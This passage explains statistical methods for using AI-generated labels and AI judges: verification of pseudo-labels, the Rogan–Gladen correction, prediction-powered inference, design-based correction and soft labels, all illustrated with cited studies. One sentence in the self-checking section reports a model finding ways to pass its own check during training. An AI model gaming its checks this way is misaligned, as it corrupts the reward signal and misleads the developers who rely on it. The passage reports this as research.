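Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions with a false majority rises sharply with difficulty. Verifying solutions changed the pseudo-label on 5.4% of AIME 2024 questions, 10.75% of AMC questions and 12.87% of MATH-500 questions. Changes were rarest on AIME, the hardest of the three, so many false majorities there probably survived. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AIME still rose from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8% with verification, a larger gain than on the easier tests. Verification was right only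 about 73% of the time, which explains why discarding every unverified solution worked less well than giving verified ones extra votes.

Checking the votes with a logic solver helped most clearly on logic puzzles in which each of two characters either always lies or always tells the truth. Training on plain votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on checked votes raised it to 78.5%.

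A model can also check its own work when checking is easier than solving. In experiments by He and colleagues, models did this on puzzles where the goal is to find a sum that reaches a target number. Self-checking worked much better than rewarding confidence, although the rewards became less accurate for a while as the model found ways to pass its own check. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

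Liao and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by a separate model, a small coding model that was much worse at AIME problems than the models it checked. For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, self-checking produced nearly all of the improvement that the separate checker did. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-checking raised accuracy only from 15.8% to 16.7%, while the separate checker raised it to 20.8%.

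## Labels from a separate AI model and how to correct them

The small coding model that checked answers for Liao and colleagues stayed the same while the other model trained. Many developers get all of their labels from a separate model that doesn't change. They run it over the data once, store its answers and train a student model on them, so nothing the student learns can change the labels. In the 80/20 mixture, class 2 vanished because each loss of examples made the next round's labels stricter. That feedback can't occur when the labeller runs only once.

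The remaining problem is measurement error, which does not average out in a larger dataset. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and their solution also applies to AI labels.

### From the true share to the measured share

Let π be the true share of positive examples, r the fraction of true positives that the labeller finds, and f the fraction of true negatives that it wrongly marks as positive. Then

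measured share = rπ + f(1 − π).

The table uses r = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

| True share | True positives found | False positives | Measured share | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.95% | 5.85% | 95% |
| 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 94.5% |
| 33.3% | 30% | 3.3% | 33.3% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 92.5% |

In the first row, 95% of the labels are right, but the measured share of positives is almost six times the true share. There are 99 negatives for every positive, so even a low error rate on negatives makes 85% of the labeller's positive labels false. False positives and false negatives cancel when the true share is f/(1 − r + f), which is one third here. The labeller overstates the share below that point and understates it above.

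Argmax labels cause this kind of error even if the labeller's probabilities are perfect. In the 80/20 example, 62.1% of class 2 (r = 0.621) and 4.5% of class 1 (f = 0.045) lie above the correct boundary, so the formula gives class 2 a share of 16% instead of 20%.

### Working back to the true share

Solving the formula for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

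The correction gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1%, for the first row of the table and (16.0 − 4.5)/(62.1 − 4.5), or 20%, for the argmax labels. It also works when the class proportions change, as long as each class still looks the same. If the two classes became equally common and the labeller kept its boundary, the labeller would put 33% of the population in class 2, and the correction would return 50%.

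The method is now common for AI judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates r and f from a set of answers that people have also marked, then applies the same formula to a model's accuracy.

However, the correction fixes only the total. Applied to single examples in the 80/20 mixture, it turns a "class 1" label into a −8% chance of belonging to class 2 and a "class 2" label into a 166% chance. These impossible values average to exactly 20% across the mixture, but they don't show which labels are wrong. A student trained on the original labels still learns the labeller's mistakes.

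### When the correction fails

The formula divides by r − f, so it is undefined if the labeller marks positives and negatives as positive at the same rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states. A small difference between r and f magnifies errors. If r − f is 0.1, an error of 1 percentage point in the measured share becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected share.

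The share of a rare class is hard to estimate even with a good labeller, because f has to be known very precisely. Suppose a developer estimates the 5% false-positive rate from 400 checked negatives. The estimate will typically be off by 1.1 percentage points, which shifts the corrected share by about 1.3 points. If the true share is 1%, this error is larger than the share itself. Reducing the error in the corrected share to 0.1 points would take about 64,000 checked negatives.

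The corrected share is negative when the measured share is below the false positive rate, f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a check of 164 pairs, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so f was about 3.2%. The study sets the corrected share to zero whenever the measured share is below 3.2%. Three mistakes are weak evidence for that cut-off, and the study also had to assume the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

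*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges for customer-transaction agents, reports a more extreme case, in which the judge flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover defects from a measured share of zero. The judge's estimated catch rate was about 20%, and if it had caught each defect independently at that rate, it would have missed all 23 less than 1% of the time. The 20% figure came from counting patterns of failure instead of single turns in a conversation, so it may not have applied to this batch.

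Error rates measured on one population can be badly wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The AI judge, Mistral Large, was poor at marking both models' answers but much worse on Gemma's, with r − f at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In its raw marks, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, made this error larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

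Fiedler recommends measuring r − f separately for each model before comparing models. This check would have revealed the problem in the biology comparison, but not in a similar comparison on mathematics questions. There, the judge's error rates for the two models did not clearly differ and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

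### Inherited and amplified bias

A student that copies the labeller exactly inherits the labeller's bias unchanged. The student amplifies that bias if it sharpens the labels it learned from or takes over as the labeller.

Sharpening matters most for borderline cases. Suppose a tenth of all documents are borderline and 40% of these are truly positive. The labeller marks 55% of the borderline documents as positive, for reasons the student cannot see in the text. A student that samples labels from its learned probabilities also marks 55% as positive, so it overstates the positive share of all documents by 1.5 percentage points. A student that gives argmax labels marks every borderline document as positive, which increases the overstatement to 6 points.

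Where the classes are easy to tell apart, sharpening can remove bias instead. If the labeller makes random errors with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the student's training data contains one group of examples with 90% positive labels and another with 5%. Choosing the majority label in each group then gives the right answer every time. Random label errors averaged out this way in the retraining experiments by Das and colleagues. The student uses the same rule in both cases, so whether the rule helps depends on how scattered or concentrated the labeller's errors are.

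Replacing the labeller with its student restarts a feedback loop. Suppose each new model makes errors with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 relative to the labels it learned from. A true share of 1% becomes 5.85% in the first labeller's output, 10% in its student's, 13.5% in the next model's and 27% in the tenth model's. The share approaches one third regardless of its true value. If the first labeller labelled the data for every generation, each student's share would stay at 10%. Constant error rates are a pessimistic assumption, since Whisper large-v3 learned from its predecessor's transcripts and made fewer errors than its predecessor. Adding new human labels in every round also limits the growth, according to the earlier (m + k)/m bound.

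### Wrong conclusions from text labelled by AI

Social scientists often use AI labels to compare groups, for example to see whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. If the labeller has the same error rates for both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by r − f, so it shrinks and a researcher may miss it. If the error rates differ, the labeller can create a difference that does not exist. Suppose that 10% of the sentences are positive in both groups, but f is 5% in one and 8% in the other. The measured shares are then 13.5% and 16.2%. Collecting more data makes this false difference look more certain. A gap of this size reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance with about 1,300 sentences per group and is far past it with 10,000.

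Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often AI labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 language models and several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of AI labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the AI labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

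GPT-4o, the best of the models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where there was none. Where there was a real difference, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, its conclusions were wrong 31% of the time. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, close to the 53% for random labels. When GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

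These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But the gains from size shrank as models grew, and going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the error rate of the Llama models by only 5 points. Even a combination of model and prompt with an F1 score of 93% (a measure that combines precision with the share of positives found) led to wrong conclusions half the time in one task. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) also warn researchers, in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, that labels which look accurate can still bias the analysis.

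Some of the disagreement comes from judging results by a significance threshold. A result that is barely significant with human labels can become barely insignificant when a handful of labels change, and errors were most common near the threshold. Baumann and colleagues also report that for 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With 90 or more combinations per task, this would usually happen even if the tests were independent and each had only a 5% risk of a false positive. The figure is therefore better evidence of the danger of picking a favourable result than of a problem with any one labeller.

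### Measuring rare violations at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses AI labels to estimate what share of views goes to content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. It draws a random sample of content, giving popular and suspicious items a higher chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and the system weights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Favouring suspicious items raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold, so the same number of labels gave a more precise estimate.

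For such rare content, false positives cause most of the error. If 0.1% of views are violations, r is 0.9 and f is also 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, almost double the true share. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false positives first, and when the measured share rises suddenly, it has experts review the items responsible before trusting the increase.

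Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected share. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate f reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or once the gap between AI and human labels is nearly as large as the changes the system is meant to detect. The first threshold is hard to check for the rarest violations. If the measured share is 0.2%, the threshold is a false-positive rate of 0.02%, and a team would need about 15,000 checked negatives with no errors to be 95% sure of staying below it.

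Dobi and colleagues also explain why estimating f from a convenient set of test items can give the wrong value. Suppose that 1% of items receive half of all views, and that f is 1% for these popular items and 0.1% for the rest. A check of randomly chosen items would put f at 0.11%, but weighted by views it is 0.55%. If the true share of violating views is 0.5%, the measured share is 1.0%, and correcting it with f = 0.11% barely changes it. The items used to estimate f therefore need to be sampled with the same weighting as the items used in the measurement.

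Changing the labeller can also change the estimate. On one policy, the share of violations a model found ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's share (Claude Opus 4.6) to 4 points above it (Gemini 3.1 Pro). An update to the model could therefore look like a change in what users see. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can check the method and the simulations but not how accurate the published figures are.

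### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

A random sample of anchor labels allows a correction that does not need r and f at all. Suppose that an AI model labels a million items and marks 25% of them as positive. People then check a random sample, in which the AI model marked 26% as positive and the human labels put the figure at 20%. The AI labels are 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for all the items is

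25% + (20% − 26%) = 19%.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The estimate is below the 20% found from human labels because the sample happened to contain slightly more AI positives than the full dataset, and probably slightly more actual positives. The method works however the labeller's errors are distributed, because the random sample contains the same mix of errors on average.

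We can also write this calculation as 20% + λ × (25% − 26%), where λ sets how much the estimate relies on the AI labels. Suppose that for every 100 checked items, the AI model and the human labels both mark 18 as positive, the AI model alone marks 8, and the human labels alone mark 2. Then r is 0.9 and f is 0.1. The table shows the results for 1,000 checked items and a very large number of unchecked ones.

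| Method | λ | Estimated share | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 20.0% | 1.26 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.67 | 19.3% | 0.87 points |
| Prediction-powered, simplest form | 1 | 19.0% | 0.98 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 18.8% | 1.19 points |

With the best λ, the AI labels help as much as doubling the number of human labels. As the labeller gets worse, the best λ shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies more on the human labels, whereas the λ that Rogan–Gladen uses, 1/(r − f), grows without limit. Fiedler tested the version with an adjustable λ and a separate set of human labels for each model. On the mathematics questions, it put Gemma 0.9 points behind, close to the true tie. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true lead of 4.8.

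Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also published in 2023, extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some items have a higher chance of being checked. It gives every item a corrected value,

AI value + (human label − AI value) / (chance of being checked),

and leaves out the second term for unchecked items. Suppose that the AI model wrongly marks ten items as positive and that each has a one-in-ten chance of a human check. On average, nine keep the value 1 and the checked one gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The ten values add up to zero, which is the correct total. A researcher then runs the regression on these values. The AI value can also come from a small model that learns from the human labels how to adjust the labeller's output. The method requires that every item has some chance of a check and that the researcher knows that chance.

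Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels, including this correction and a related one called confidence-driven inference. Simply replacing some AI labels with human ones left the rate of false findings at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference cut it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But both corrections missed real differences much more often than simple replacement did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no AI labels gave a false-finding rate of about 10%. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, the best overall result of any method.

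Small human samples have an advantage partly because they rarely produce any finding, true or false. The table above suggests that good AI labels should add precision, so it is still surprising that the corrected methods did no better. One explanation is that the best λ must be estimated, and estimates from a small sample are poor. The possible gain is also limited. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, an unbiased correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

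### Trading some bias for less random error

Frankel and colleagues apply the same correction to training language models. At each training step, their method, prediction-powered training, computes three gradients of the loss: one from the human labels, one from the AI labels on the same examples, and one from the AI labels on a much larger set without human labels. It then multiplies the difference between the two AI gradients by λ and adds the result to the human gradient. This gives the right direction on average, but some random error remains that only more human labels can reduce. With n human labels, the variance cannot fall below S/n, where S is the part of the variation in the human gradients that the AI gradients cannot predict.

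ABC-Align accepts some bias to get below that floor. It combines the gradients as

a × (human) + b × (AI, large set) + (1 − a − b) × (AI, same examples).

If B is the average error of the AI gradient, the combined gradient has a bias of (1 − a)B. Setting a to 1 removes the bias, and setting a to 0 and b to 1 means training on the AI labels alone. With an unlimited number of AI labels, the value of a that minimises the total error is

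a = B² / (B² + S/n).

The formula also applies to the share of positives in the last example, where B is 6 points. With 1,000 checked items, a is 0.98 and the method changes almost nothing. With 50, a falls to 0.71, which biases the estimate by 1.8 points towards the AI labels but reduces its typical total error from 3.9 points to 3.3. These figures assume that B is known. In practice, B has to be estimated from the same few human labels, so the real gain is smaller.

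In the main experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them. They kept the human preferences for 1% of the examples and simulated an AI labeller for the rest by reversing 20% of the preferences at random. The reward model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred answer 77% of the time, compared with 70% for an unbiased prediction-powered method and 64% for training on the human labels alone. ABC-Align also led by 2 to 3 points when they trained a chatbot directly on preferences, and by about 2 points on school mathematics problems.

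Random reversals are the easiest kind of error to average out, so a further test with real AI labellers is more relevant. With human labels for 5% of the examples, ABC-Align was 3 to 7 points ahead of the next-best method. But it also gained 5 points with a labeller that had random weights and agreed with people no more often than chance. Those labels carried no information about human judgments, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps smoother training. Some of the other gains may have the same source.

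The remaining bias also matters more for estimating a class share than for ranking answers. A model that ranks answers slightly better overall is useful even if it is biased towards the labeller's preferences. In an estimate of a class share, the same bias would be an error that no number of AI labels could remove. It disappears only as human labels accumulate and *a* approaches 1.

### Full probabilities or argmax labels

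An AI labeller can usually report a probability for each class, but developers who keep only the argmax label discard these probabilities. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether this affects regression results. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for class probabilities on three sets of texts: news sentences that state facts or opinions, online comments that may be hate speech, and reports of protests. They took the argmax labels from the same answers, so the regressions they compared differed only in how much of each answer they used.

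Probabilities gave a smaller error than argmax labels in only five of nine comparisons without human labels, but in all nine with human correction. With correction, they reduced the error by 3% to 21% when the correction used the AI output directly, and by 0.6% to 4% when a small model first learned to adjust the output, as in design-based supervised learning. The table shows the typical error of the regression coefficients for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points. The first number in each pair is for probabilities and the second is for argmax labels.

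| Texts | No correction | Prediction-powered | Design-based | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 16.8 / 12.3 | 9.8 / 12.4 | 11.3 / 11.5 | 12.4 |
| Online comments | 3.8 / 3.3 | 5.6 / 6.3 | 4.8 / 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Protest reports | 4.1 / 3.4 | 4.5 / 5.4 | 4.3 / 4.4 | 5.2 |

Soft labels protected the estimates in the earlier examples because the probabilities were correct. Qwen's evidently were not, since using them uncorrected was worse than using its argmax labels on all three sets. With correction, the probabilities don't need to be correct, but they do need to contain information that the argmax labels lack. For example, among news sentences that a model classed as factual, a higher probability generally went with more of the five human annotators choosing "factual". The argmax label is the same for all of these sentences, so it doesn't capture that difference. In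 a simulation where the probabilities contained nothing beyond the argmax label, soft and argmax labels gave identical results with design-based correction.

Keeping the probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed for the same precision by about 6% to 12% on the news sentences, 7% to 11% on the protest reports and at most 6% on the comments. These savings are small, but still worthwhile because the probabilities take up almost no storage.

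In the last two rows of the table, uncorrected labels gave the smallest errors, because the AI model's bias was smaller than the random error from using only 300 to 450 human labels. On the news sentences, the bias was large enough that correction reduced the error. A researcher needs some human labels to know which case applies, and only the corrected estimate's error keeps shrinking as more human labels are added.

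### Human error, uneven checking and rare classes

Every method here corrects the AI labels towards the human ones, so it keeps any errors in the human labels. If people overlook a tenth of the true positives in the example with 19%, the true share is 21%, and more checking by the same people would not reveal the error. Dobi and colleagues found that the majority vote of three human reviewers scored about 3 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer, so one reviewer's labels are a noisy reference for the correction.

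A majority vote helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, argue that ambiguous tasks cause people and AI models to make the same errors. They propose having new human annotators label a small sample using the same instructions as the AI model. Errors that both make roughly indicate how much of the problem comes from the task. If both misread an unclear rule in the same way, their labels agree and the correction is zero.

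Checking AI positives and AI negatives at different rates can make a corrected estimate worse than an uncorrected one. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to balance the classes in their test set, which is sensible for judging a labeller but risky for estimating a share. Suppose that people check 500 AI positives and 500 AI negatives in the earlier example. They would find about 36% positives in a set where the AI model marked 50%. Subtracting this 14-point difference from the AI model's overall 25% gives 11%. Rogan–Gladen, using error rates from the same set, is even further off at about 1%. Weighting the two halves by their real shares, 25% and 75%, brings the estimate back to 19%, so researchers must record how they chose the items. Weighting can't correct a sample that contains only items the AI model flagged, because that sample leaves out every positive the model missed.

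Even a proper random sample may contain too few anchors from a rare class. If 1% of items are positive, a sample of 100 contains no positives 37% of the time. Checking more of the items the AI model marked positive, with suitable weights, quickly shows how many are false. Missed positives are much harder to count. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, only about one in 940 of the items marked negative is really positive, so if humans check 1,000 of them, the estimate of missed positives could depend on a single item.
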